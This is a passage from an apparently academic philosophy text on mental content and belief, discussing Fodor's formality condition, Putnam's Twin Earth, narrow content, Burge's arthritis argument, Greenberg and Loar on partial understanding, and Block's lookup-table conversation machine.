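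Fodor borrowed the phrase and defended the policy. He starts from the idea that thinking is computation. A computation depends on the formal properties of symbols, roughly their shapes, and these don't include whether a symbol is true or refers to anything. So mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. Fodor calls this the formality condition. He admits he can't say exactly what "formal" means, except that we can specify a formal operation without mentioning truth, reference or meaning.

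Even in perception, the immediate causes of behaviour are all inside the person. When Macbeth seems to see a dagger, his visual system enters a symbol into his mind. This may happen because there is a dagger in front of him, because he is hallucinating, or because one of Descartes's demons is producing the symbol. As long as the symbol is the same, he will go on to think and try to do the same things. Anything outside Macbeth can affect his behaviour only by first affecting him, so a psychologist who wants to know how the immediate causes of his behaviour work can ignore his surroundings.

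This policy excludes some states that look thoroughly psychological. Nobody can know what is false or see what isn't there, so knowing and seeing both depend on how things are outside the person. If we accept the formality condition, there could be a psychology of belief but not, strictly speaking, a psychology of knowledge.

Fodor thought researchers were already following the policy, whatever they said about it. His example is Terry Winograd's computer program, which answered questions about a set of blocks, made plans to rearrange them and reported what it had done. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if they did. All the program's beliefs, as Fodor put it, were therefore false, and this made no difference to how it worked. Fodor did not suggest that people are in the same position. He was sure he could think about the baseball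 pitcher Robin Roberts, but he doubted there would ever be a science of the relation that made this possible.

He had two further arguments. The first concerns how we describe what people want. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so in a sense he wanted to marry his mother. Predicting his behaviour from that description would go badly wrong, because he thought of her as Jocasta. Fodor concludes that psychology should classify people's attitudes by how they represent things. But the example shows only that we can't explain Oedipus's behaviour just by saying which woman he wanted to marry. We could still classify his desire both by how he represented her and by who she was.

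The other argument is practical. A science of how thoughts connect with their objects would have to describe those objects in terms that appear in laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" is not such a description of salt, and Fodor thinks we need something like "NaCl". Psychologists would therefore have to wait for chemists before studying thoughts about salt, and for all the other sciences before studying thoughts in general. This seems too pessimistic, because scientists often find useful regularities before they know what underlies them. For example, people could discover that eating salt makes us thirsty without ever having heard of sodium.

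### Twin Earth

The best-known difficulty for the policy comes from a thought experiment in Putnam's paper. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours and where some people speak English. The liquid they call "water" is not H₂O but a substance with a long formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes and seas, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from H₂O without a chemical test.

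Putnam argues that two people can be in the same narrow psychological state and mean different things by the same word. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. Astronauts from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same there as it does here, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. Putnam argues that the word already applied to different liquids in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth had the same feelings and the same inner monologue, but Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his twin's applied to XYZ. When people teach the word by pointing at a glass, they mean it to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it may take centuries of science to find out what that is.

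(The example has a flaw, which is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's twin can't really be an exact duplicate. Putnam has another version that avoids this, in which aluminium and molybdenum have changed places and so have their names.)

Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon applied his argument to beliefs. Suppose a spaceship brings a beaker of XYZ to Earth, and Oscar looks at it and thinks "that is water". He is wrong. If his twin looked at the same beaker and had a thought he would express in the same words, the twin would be right. One belief can't be both true and false of the same beaker, so they must have different beliefs. Oscar believes that the beaker contains water, and his twin does not. Burge's arthritis case supports the similar conclusion that people's beliefs can differ because their communities use a word differently.

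We correctly attribute different beliefs to Oscar and his twin, but everything inside them that causes their behaviour is the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies beliefs with inner causes. Interpretationists have less trouble with it. Davidson's interpreter works out what people believe partly by noticing what they are responding to, so she would naturally attribute beliefs about H₂O to Oscar and beliefs about XYZ to his twin.

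Most philosophers accept at least part of Putnam's conclusion, which they call externalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates, though, when she says in the New Statesman that "we're all externalists now." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes several holdouts, including Gabriel Segal, who points to concepts like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. There is no phlogiston, so the surroundings can't have supplied the concept's content in the way that water supplied Oscar's. But the concept helps explain how those chemists reasoned and acted. Segal suspects that the contents that explain behaviour don't depend on the surroundings even when the substance exists.

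### What Oscar and his twin have in common

Many philosophers tried to accept the Twin Earth argument and still treat beliefs as inner causes of behaviour by distinguishing two kinds of content. Wide content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, and narrow content is the same in any two people who are internally identical. If Oscar is thirsty and thinks "there is water in the kitchen", he will go to the kitchen. His twin will do the same, and plausibly something in the content of their thoughts explains why they both go.

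Fodor developed this into an argument in 1987. Our beliefs cause our behaviour because of their contents. But a thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like in itself. Lifting a hundred kilograms on the Moon doesn't make an astronaut stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth, because a fair comparison would put them in the same place. By this test Oscar and his twin have the same powers, since they would turn the same tap in either kitchen. Their wide contents differ, so wide content can't give their beliefs these powers. Beliefs must therefore have narrow contents too.

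To say what a narrow content is, Fodor treated it as a function that takes a context and gives truth conditions. The context includes the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, as well as those he is in now. Take Oscar's thought that a certain beaker contains water. Let *c* be the context in which he acquired the concept, let *s*(*c*) be the liquid that fills the lakes there, and let *w* be any situation in which we want to know whether the thought is true. Its narrow content is then the function *N* such that

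*N*(*c*)(*w*) = true if the beaker in *w* contains *s*(*c*), and false if it doesn't.

On Earth *s*(*c*) is H₂O and on Twin Earth it is XYZ, which gives the following results.

| Where the thinker acquired the concept | Beaker contains H₂O | Beaker contains XYZ | Beaker contains sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | True | False | False |
| Twin Earth | False | True | False |

Each row is a wide content. The upper row gives the truth conditions of Oscar's thought, and the lower row gives those of his twin's. The narrow content they share is the rule that generates the whole table. If a spaceship moved Oscar to Twin Earth, his thought would keep the upper row's content for a time, so he would be wrong whenever he called a glass of XYZ "water". After many years there, his thoughts might come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change.

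### Stich's case against belief in psychology

Stich thought that psychologists who ignored people's surroundings should also stop using ordinary beliefs in their explanations. In *Autonomous psychology and the belief/desire thesis*, he defends a principle of autonomy, according to which a human being and an exact replica "will be psychologically identical" (quoted in Lancaster University's *The Status of Folk Psychology 2*).

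Suppose somebody built a replica of a woman called Rosa this morning. Rosa believes that she has been to Lisbon, and she has. The replica would say the same thing with the same conviction, but she has never been there. If a true belief and a false one must be different beliefs, Rosa and her replica don't share this belief, so by the principle of autonomy psychology shouldn't mention it. The same reasoning applies to beliefs about water, and to many beliefs about particular people and places. Stich concludes that many, perhaps most, of our explanations in terms of belief and desire conflict with the principle.

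His second reason is that belief reports depend too much on the person who makes them. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, another chapter of his 1983 book, he analyses "S believes that p" as meaning, roughly, that S is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would normally cause me to say "p". So when the girl's mother says that her daughter believes tomorrow is Tuesday, she is comparing the girl's state with one of her own. The match may be good enough if they are packing a swimming bag but not nearly good enough if they are talking about calendars. In Marras's summary, Stich's complaint is that the way we individuate such states is irremediably vague and relative to context and observer, which makes it unsuitable for science.

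Stich thinks that common sense takes beliefs to be inner states with a characteristic causal role, so he regards it as an open question whether there are any. He proposed that cognitive science should describe inner states by their syntax and leave out what they mean. On this approach, we can explain why the girl fetches the towel without mentioning Tuesday, by saying that her brain contains a symbol of a certain shape, which interacts with other symbols according to certain rules.

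With this change, psychology would lose important general explanations. Two people who believe that the building is on fire will both head for the stairs, even if one thinks in pictures and the other in words. Common sense explains what both of them do by the belief they share. A psychologist who could mention only the shapes of their mental symbols would need two unrelated explanations.

### The science of vision

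In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge argued that good psychology takes a subject's surroundings into account. His main example is David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system gets from patterns of light on the retina to a description of the objects in view.

To judge depth, for example, the visual system has to match each point in the left eye's image with the corresponding point in the right eye's. The images alone allow far too many pairings. Marr proposed that the system rules most of them out by using two facts about the physical world: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth. The process gives the right answer only because the world is usually like that. So Marr's theory explains how people manage to see by reference to the things they see, and Burge argued that it classifies visual states partly by what normally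 causes them.

Burge supported this with a case like Twin Earth. Suppose a certain visual state in an animal usually results from a thin shadow and represents one. Occasionally a crack produces the state, and the animal misperceives the crack as a shadow. In another world, where light behaves differently, the same physical state always results from cracks. Burge says the state would represent a crack there.

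Segal replied that in both worlds the state might represent something less specific that covers both shadows and cracks. Frances Egan also rejected Burge's reading of Marr. *Content, computation and externalism* reports that Burge thinks the contents of a system's states help determine which computations it performs, but that most philosophers think computational theories identify states by syntax alone.

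Burge's answer to the argument from local causes does not depend on who is right about Marr. He accepts that causes are local, but denies that we must classify things by what is inside them. An organ physically just like a heart could, in some other animal, have the function of pumping waste. A surgeon might be able to swap the two organs, but a biologist would still have good reason to distinguish them. I find this convincing as a point about classification.

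It does not count against the formality condition, though, because the process that matches the two images could respond only to patterns in them, even if scientists describe its results in terms of surfaces.

### The trouble with narrow content

Narrow content also proved hard to specify. We can't state the narrow content of Oscar's thought in English, because the English word "water" has a wide content. And the function has no truth conditions without a context. If we know only that someone has the thought in the table, we can't say whether that thought is true of a beaker of XYZ, so it is unclear why we should call what Oscar shares with his twin a content.

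One could try to supply truth conditions by asking whether the thought would be true in the context in which the thinker has it. It would be true on Earth if the beaker held H₂O and on Twin Earth if it held XYZ, so it would amount to something like "that beaker contains the liquid from our lakes". But we have to decide which contexts count as ones in which someone has this thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that every obvious answer fails. If we require only a mental sentence of the same shape, we include worlds in which that sentence means that dogs have fur. If we require the same wide content, we exclude Oscar's twin. If we require the same narrow content, we assume what we set out to define.

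Block had earlier suggested that the narrow content of a concept is its role in reasoning. This works well for "and", since anyone who infers "P and Q" from P and Q, and infers each from "P and Q", plausibly means *and*. It works less well for "water", because if every inference counts, Oscar's concept changes whenever he learns something new about water, and hardly any two people have the same concept.

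Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2018) doubt that any version of narrow content is useful. Two duplicates in identical offices might each think "I am in room 250" when one of them is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content, but only one is true. We can allow for this by saying that the content is true relative to one person and false relative to the other. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that we would have to keep adding such qualifications until we no longer had a reasonable notion of content.

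By the mid-1990s Fodor himself had given up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology. He had come to think that cases like Twin Earth were too rare to worry about. He argued that people whose inner symbols work in the same way nearly always think about the same things, so psychologists can state their laws in terms of wide content.

### An inner cause with an outer content

Fodor could give up narrow content without giving up inner symbols, because he distinguished psychological laws from the mechanisms that implement them. For example, it is roughly a law that tall parents tend to have tall children, but the mechanism involves genes, and nothing in it responds to how tall the parents are. Similarly, it may be a law that people who want water and believe there is some in the kitchen tend to go there, even if the mechanism responds only to the shapes of symbols.

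The demand for an inner cause doesn't depend on the view that a belief's content is fixed entirely by what is inside the head. Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn. A burn is a condition of the skin, and it makes people wince when they put on a shirt, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Oscar's belief could likewise be a state of his brain that makes him go to the kitchen, and count as a belief about water only because of the lakes and rivers he grew up with.

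We don't need to mention water to explain how Oscar's legs move, since his twin walks to his own kitchen in just the same way. But we also want to explain why Oscar got a drink of water, which his twin never did, and that explanation depends on what Oscar's belief was about.

This means that psychological possession of a concept requires more than an inner state that guides behaviour. Oscar's twin has a state that guides his behaviour exactly as Oscar's does, but he lacks the concept of water. Similarly, we might find the state that makes the girl go upstairs for her towel and still be unable to tell, from looking inside her, whether it is about Tuesday. We would also need to know how she is connected to the things around her, including the people who taught her the word "Tuesday".

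## The view that shared practice settles which concepts a person has

The people who taught the girl the word "Tuesday" may affect what she believes as well as how she talks. Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that a person could have had different beliefs if his community had used a word differently, even if nothing inside him were different. Burge's example changes only how other people use the word, whereas Oscar and his twin live among different liquids.

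### The man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh

Burge's argument has three steps. First, he describes a man with many beliefs that we would naturally report with the word "arthritis". He thinks that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

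Next, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. He has the same body, illnesses and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times, up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatic complaints, including the one he thinks he has in his thigh. So he uses the word correctly when he says that he has arthritis there.

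Burge argues that in this second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, and he knows no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. He has some other belief about his thigh, which we have no everyday word to report. Burge concludes that what the man believes depends partly on his social environment. The doctor's reply doesn't affect this, since we can suppose that the man dies before the doctor replies.

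This is awkward for an interpretationist who looks only at the man's own behaviour. He makes the same sounds and movements in both situations, so an interpreter who knew nothing about his neighbours would have to assign him the same beliefs. She could avoid this by treating the neighbours' use of "arthritis" as evidence, but then his beliefs would no longer depend on his behaviour alone. Willis notes in *Burge and Belief* that Davidson instead rejected Burge's conclusion, denying in 1987 that what people think varies with their social context in this way.

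### Taking reports at face value

Pitt argues in *Loar's Compromised Internalism* that the argument depends mainly on its first step. Suppose the man has the same concept in both situations, one that covers rheumatic complaints in limbs as well as joints. We can call such complaints "limb trouble". He would then believe, perhaps truly, that he has limb trouble in his thigh, and his only mistake would be to think that "arthritis" is the English word for it. Moving him to another community would change what his words mean but not what he thinks. To rule this out, Burge needs it to be literally true that the man believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

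Burge thinks so because people would describe the man this way even after discovering his mistake, and because he thinks we should take ordinary descriptions literally unless something counts against it. For example, Burge used to believe that a fortnight was ten days, and he reports that old belief using the word he had misunderstood. The patient's reaction to his doctor also fits Burge's description. If the patient had been thinking about limb trouble all along, he might have asked what doctors call the condition he has in both his wrists and his thigh. Instead, he concludes that he was wrong about his illness.

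Burge accepts that we shouldn't take some reports literally, such as slips of the tongue. In 1979 he was still tempted to interpret literally someone who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink, and to say that this person believes an orangutan is a fruit drink. According to Pitt, he has since changed his mind.

Pitt thinks the exceptions undermine the argument. He imagines a woman called Marge who announces that you can tell the quality of a diamond by how many faucets it has, and who sticks to the word when people query it. On reflection, everyone would agree that she is thinking about facets, not plumbing, yet it would be natural to say that she believes good diamonds have a lot of faucets. So a report can be natural without being literally true. Pitt adds an objection that goes back to Fodor. Since arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints, "arthritis in the thigh" is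 a contradiction, and a charitable interpreter tries not to attribute contradictions to people. The interpreter can reinterpret the word instead, as in Davidson's example of the friend and the "yawl".

Marge's case shows that naturalness isn't enough. But it is easy to say what she was thinking, because English has a word for it, and she would presumably agree that she had facets in mind. We had to invent "limb trouble" for Burge's patient, and we can't tell from anything he has said or done whether it includes backache. The literal report may therefore be the most accurate one we have. It doesn't make him irrational either, because he can't be expected to notice a contradiction that depends on a definition he has never learned.

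### Possessing a concept and meeting the conditions for a report

Peacocke agrees with Burge that such reports can be true, but he bases his theory of concepts on people who understand them fully. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he gives each concept a possession condition, which states what full mastery of it requires. As Greenberg (2007) explains in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, Peacocke thinks that certain steps in thought are distinctive of each concept, and that someone who has mastered it finds those steps compelling without inferring them from anything else. For example, a woman who thinks that it is cold and wet will find it compelling that it is wet, without needing a further premise. She must also find the step compelling because it is a step of that kind, and not accept it only because a teacher told her to.

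The conditions for truly reporting that someone has a belief are much weaker. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes three that Peacocke regards as jointly sufficient for a report containing the word "red":

1. The person is willing to assert sincerely some sentence that contains "red" or a translation of it.
2. He has some minimal knowledge of what the word stands for, such as that it is a colour.
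3. He defers to other members of his linguistic community in his use of the word.

Burge's patient meets the corresponding conditions for "arthritis". He sincerely says that he has arthritis in his thigh, knows that it is a disease, and takes his doctor's word for where it can occur.

Peacocke's attribution conditions resemble nominal possession, since both allow a report to be true because of how a community uses a word, even if the person's own grasp of the concept is poor. But Peacocke's conditions are stricter. A dog fails the first because it asserts nothing, although Bealer counts animals among those who may have concepts nominally. It is less clear what it would take for a chatbot to defer. Whether someone meets Peacocke's conditions also depends partly on facts about his own mind, such as what he knows and whom he trusts.

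The other half of the comparison is less close. Psychological possession requires an inner state that has the right content and helps to cause behaviour, but it doesn't require mastery. Burge's patient has a state that sends him to the doctor. If that state is about arthritis, he possesses the concept psychologically, even though he fails Peacocke's possession condition, but if it is about limb trouble, he possesses the concept of arthritis only nominally. Peacocke's distinction doesn't settle whether the state is about arthritis or limb trouble.

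Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to say someone has a concept but only partly understands it. Abath quotes Kent Bach, who says he has "no idea what it is to think with a concept that one incompletely understands", because he can't see what understanding a concept could be beyond possessing it. Burge's own answer, from 1993, distinguishes a concept from a thinker's conception of it. The concept of arthritis applies to whatever arthritis really is, and the patient's conception is what he would say if asked to explain the word. So the patient can think with the concept while holding a mistaken conception.

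Abath suggests a simpler description, on which the patient knows in part what arthritis is. We can know in part who came to a party, and Abath thinks we can know in part what arthritis is too. The patient has many true answers to that question and one false answer. Knowing that something is so, by contrast, doesn't come in degrees, and it sounds odd to say that Alice knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. Abath's description makes incomplete understanding less mysterious, but it can't be used to defend Burge's first step, because the patient's answer is a false one about arthritis only if his belief was about arthritis to begin with.

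### Newton, the judges and the limits of deference

Greenberg thinks that philosophers have overstated the importance of deference, because people also attribute partly understood concepts to thinkers who defer to nobody. For instance, some judges wrote opinions before they encountered economic theory. A reader might naturally say that one of them thought a precaution worth taking when its expected utility exceeded its cost. The judge probably hadn't mastered the concept of expected utility, and may not have known that anyone else used it.

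Isaac Newton is a stronger example. He had many thoughts about the limits of particular series, and they were often correct. But even his best explanations of what a limit was were confused, and arguably no one else at the time fully understood the concept either, so he had no expert to defer to.

In other cases an expert is available but the thinker has no inclination to defer. One woman learns a difficult concept at school and gradually stops understanding it without noticing. Another fully understands the word "sofa" but develops a theory that sofas are really religious artefacts. She knows what everybody else thinks about sofas and believes they are wrong.

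A critic could say that these reports are just a convenient way of talking, that they attribute a related concept the thinker does understand, or, more harshly, that they are all false. Such a response is tempting in the case of the judge, who may simply have weighed likely harm against expense. Another critic might say that mastering a concept is easier than Greenberg supposes, so the judge had mastered it after all. Greenberg replies that mastery must at least involve appreciating what distinguishes the concept from every other concept.

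In his thesis, *Thoughts Without Masters* (2010), Greenberg argues that reinterpretations don't give a persuasive overall account. In the 2007 paper, he attacks the reason for wanting them. Most theories of content, he argues, assume that having a concept means being disposed to get it right. On one kind of theory, people have a concept if they are disposed to make the inferences that define it. On another, they have the concept of red if some symbol in their minds responds reliably to red things. Such theories allow for mistakes people make because they are drunk or the light is bad. They have more trouble with someone who would go wrong even in ideal conditions because he doesn't understand the concept, and they tend to imply that he has a different concept and understands it well.

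Philosophers who hold these theories usually make an exception for deference. This exception would give them a reason to accept that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis while reinterpreting Newton, but only if they can explain why deference matters. Greenberg considers two explanations.

Fodor held that deferring to experts gives people the experts' own dispositions. He compared experts to instruments: we can use a botanist to detect elms, just as we use litmus paper to detect acid. But people who use litmus paper look at it before they decide whether something is acid, whereas people who defer usually judge for themselves first and change their minds only if someone corrects them. Burge's patient, for example, had already decided that he had arthritis in his thigh when he spoke to his doctor.

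Greenberg argues that being willing to accept correction doesn't make someone a reliable detector of jazz. His example is a person who can't recognise jazz but defers to a friend who can. The friend may be out of the room, keep her opinion to herself, or be tired and get it wrong. She can also correct only what he says, so he will often think that something is jazz without her ever finding out.

Fodor's full theory is more complicated, but Greenberg thinks it has the same problem. According to Fodor, a mental symbol can respond to many things and still refer to only one of them, as long as its responses to the others depend on its response to that one. So the patient's symbol would refer to arthritis only if his tendency to apply it to his thigh depended on a link, through his doctor, with real arthritis. But if his doctor retired tomorrow and he could find no other, he would still think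 what he thinks now about his thigh.

This first explanation doesn't help Peacocke's theory either. The possession condition requires a person to find the inference compelling in its own right, and someone who makes it because an expert approves of it doesn't find it compelling in that way.

The second explanation is that deference is just another way of having a concept. This is how Greenberg understands Peacocke's attribution conditions. He objects that it doesn't explain what the patient and his doctor have in common that makes both of their thoughts count as thoughts about arthritis. And a theorist who adds a clause for deference has no obvious reason not to add others for Newton and the judges.

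This seems right, but it depends on accepting that Burge's patient really does have thoughts about arthritis. A theorist who denied this could still hold that having a concept depends on mastering it, and could reinterpret every case in the same way. Greenberg's argument is effective against the popular compromise that accepts the patient's case but rejects Newton's.

### What a thinker is answerable to

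Greenberg tentatively proposes that having a concept is, at least in part, being answerable to its standards, whether or not one is disposed to meet them. He compares this to chess, where a player who isn't disposed to follow all the rules may still be subject to them, although someone who pushed the pieces around at random might not be. Deference, taking part in an activity, and trying to understand a subject can all help to make a person answerable to a standard. This is a more plausible role for deference than giving a person an expert's abilities. Greenberg acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete, because he doesn't say in general what makes a thinker answerable to one standard and not another.

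Newton's case also creates a difficulty for the view that shared practice settles which concepts a person has. The practice of his contemporaries couldn't have supplied the concept of a limit if none of them understood it. If the practice of later mathematicians supplied it, then what Newton thought in the seventeenth century would depend on how people talked long after he died. Greenberg suggests that facts about the subject matter might help determine which concepts a person has. Samples of copper share an underlying physical nature and weeds don't, and this difference may have helped to make "copper" a word for a natural kind, and "weed" not, before anyone knew about it. If so, our practice of attributing thoughts to Newton is evidence about what he thought, but social practice alone didn't determine it.

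### Loar's two kinds of content

In "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988), Brian Loar argued that ordinary reports often leave out what we need to know to explain someone's behaviour. This is another reason to distrust them, and it doesn't depend on deference.

His example, which Pitt discusses, is a man called Paul who wrongly thinks that "cat" is the name of two kinds of animal, one with tails and one without. Nobody else knows about his mistake, so when he says "cats have tails" on one occasion and "cats don't have tails" on another, his friends report him in the same words. Loar accepts that both reports are true. Yet Paul isn't contradicting himself, because he has a different kind of animal in mind each time. We also can't tell from the reports whether he will be surprised by the tailless cat on his neighbour's wall, since that depends on which kind he takes it to be.

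Loar concludes that two true reports can use the same word in the same sense even though the beliefs they report play different parts in a person's thinking. He therefore distinguishes a belief's social content from its psychological content. The social content is what a that-clause expresses, and it depends on what words mean in the community. The psychological content is how the thinker himself conceives of things, and this is the content that explains what he does. Burge's patient has beliefs with different social contents in the two communities, but he goes to the doctor in both because their psychological content is the same.

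Seymour (1992) takes a similar view in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*. He regards the arthritis case as more fundamental than the arguments about physical surroundings, but holds that it affects only everyday attributions, not thoughts as cognitive psychology classifies them.

Pitt rejects social content altogether. In his version of the story, one of Paul's two kinds of "cat" is a giant salamander that mimics cats. Paul mutters that the cat next door is stalking crickets, and his aunt Lydia reports that he believes a cat is stalking crickets. If her report is literally true, Paul believes that there is a feline mammal in the yard. But he has in mind a feline amphibian, so a single belief would have two incompatible contents. Pitt finds this absurd and fears that it would make people's mental lives incoherent on a large scale.

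Loar can reasonably reply that Paul would be incoherent only if he thought of the animal as both a mammal and an amphibian, and he doesn't. The first content reflects how his words connect with everyone else's, and the second how he sees the situation.

Pitt's other criticism is harder to answer. Loar claimed that that-clauses can't capture psychological content, and that "we lack forms of words conventionally designed for reporting personal conceivings". But Pitt has just used a that-clause to tell us what Paul has in mind, that there is a feline amphibian in the yard. Loar could reply that "amphibian" has a social meaning too, which Paul may also have got wrong. Still, as long as people sometimes grasp what their community means by a word, some reports should match how the believer thinks.

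Loar's distinction is closer than Peacocke's to the one between nominal and psychological possession. If Loar is right about Burge's patient, the inner state that leads the man to see his doctor doesn't have the content we report, so he has the concept of arthritis only nominally. But on Loar's strict view, the doctor also has it only nominally, since no that-clause captures how she conceives of arthritis either. Nobody would then possess any concept psychologically, if that requires the inner content to match the report. With Pitt's correction, we can say that the doctor possesses the concept psychologically and the patient might not.

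### Does Burge show that attribution is enough?

On Burge's argument, moving the man from one community to another changes his beliefs because "arthritis" means something different in each. An ascriptivist might conclude that the community decides what he believes, but the difference in meaning doesn't depend on anyone's having attributed a belief to him. If his neighbours never credited him with any thoughts, as the villagers never credited their dogs with any, he would still, by the same argument, believe that he had arthritis in his thigh.

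Attributing a belief to something isn't enough to give it that belief either. If all the nurses in a hospital started saying that the old lift thinks it has arthritis, the lift still wouldn't believe that. Burge starts with a rational, intelligent man who speaks good English and already has many beliefs about his health. The man has a mind in both communities, and each community's usage helps determine which thoughts he has. The argument doesn't explain what gives him thoughts in the first place.

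Social facts are also only part of Burge's view. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014) says that many kinds of mental state depend on a creature's relations to its physical environment, and only in some cases on its relations to a social one. The view allows beliefs to be inner causes, like the sunburn in Davidson's comparison. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, credits him with showing that meanings are in the head after all.

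Burge's argument helps defend everyday attributions of belief to people who only partly understand their words. If he is right, a speaker can have beliefs about arthritis or Tuesday without being able to explain correctly what either is. But his argument lowers the standard for having a particular concept only for someone who can already think, so it gives us no reason to credit a thermostat with beliefs just because it is useful to talk as if it had them.

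## Whether a belief must be a cause inside the system

A thermostat behaves like a believer in only a few situations, so it is easy to doubt that it believes anything. That doubt is harder to defend when a machine behaves like a believer whatever anyone says to it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could keep up its side of any hour-long typed conversation but that, he thought, had "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, sensible behaviour isn't enough for belief, and how it is produced matters too. But it would take a further argument to show that each belief must be a separate cause inside the believer.

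### A machine that looks everything up

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which the second person's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what one person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth, and it continues this way, only matching and copying.

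The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, possible strings of 1,000 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so Block estimated the number of meaningful conversations. He started from George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say. Since the judge types only half the sentences, this would take about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, which is still impractical.

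If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares this to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop thinking he is a genius, although his moves are as good as ever.

Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983), involving a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio, like a marionette. The computer stores a vast but finite list of conditionals specifying what a typical person with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The body therefore does whatever a person would do, though nothing in the body or the computer seems to be thinking.

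If surgeons kept a woman's brain in a laboratory and connected it to her body by radio, she could still believe that it was raining, so the distance to Mars isn't what disqualifies the marionette. If a human puppeteer worked the marionette, the beliefs behind its movements would be the puppeteer's. Block makes the same point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because somebody at the other end hears the questions. But his programmers never hear the questions, because they finished their work before the conversation began.

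Both machines contain many inner causes, since each entry in the list can cause a particular response, but they lack a common cause for related responses. Suppose the judge tells Block's machine that the building is on fire, and ten minutes later asks whether it would like to stay for another hour. It replies that it would rather leave. If the judge had said that the building was "burning", the machine would have used different entries and again given a sensible reply. But the two sets of entries may have nothing in common inside the machine. They agree because the programmers, who knew about fires, wrote both. In a person, we would expect the same piece of information to cause both replies.

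### How an interpretationist can respond

One response is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning, however different its mechanisms were from ours. But it would be hard to say what the machine believed. If we went by its replies, we would conclude that it had a nephew and a lifetime of memories, but these are Aunt Bertha's.

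An interpretationist might instead blame the machine's lack of intelligence on its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. For example, it knows nothing about events after the programmers finished the list. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Block replies that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. He also argues that listing responses would work for more than typed conversation. Intelligent Martians could have eyes that deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures. There are finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list responses to those too, and put the list in an unintelligent robot that acts as sensibly as a person.

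A second response, a form of supplemented interpretationism, adds a condition on internal processing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. We could therefore require that a system behave sensibly without such a search. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, that the way a system produces its behaviour matters. He also doubts that the condition is the right one. People may only postpone the exponential growth long enough to get by. And a computer that worked out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body might meet the condition, though Block thinks it would not be intelligent. His verdict on this computer is less convincing than his verdict on the list, because the simulation would have to keep track of changes in your brain when you learned about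 a fire and use them to work out everything you did afterwards.

The remaining response is that we can ignore a machine that couldn't exist. Block answers that a claim about what intelligence *is* must hold for every conceivable machine, including those that break the laws of physics. This is a good answer to the constitutive interpretationist, who says that believing consists in being interpretable. It has less force against someone who, like McCarthy, doesn't expect the concept of belief to work in every conceivable case. She could say that nothing in our universe can talk like a person for an hour without storing and reusing information, so an hour of sensible talk is excellent evidence of belief. But this treats behaviour as evidence of something else, which sounds a lot like an inner condition.

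Adding a condition on processing seems the best of these responses, and interpretationists concede less by adding it than they might expect. Block says his argument rules out one way of producing behaviour but doesn't specify the right way. He imagines Martians who publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on very different principles from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So we could agree with him about the list and still deny that beliefs are separate inner states.

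### Depending on a belief and being produced by it

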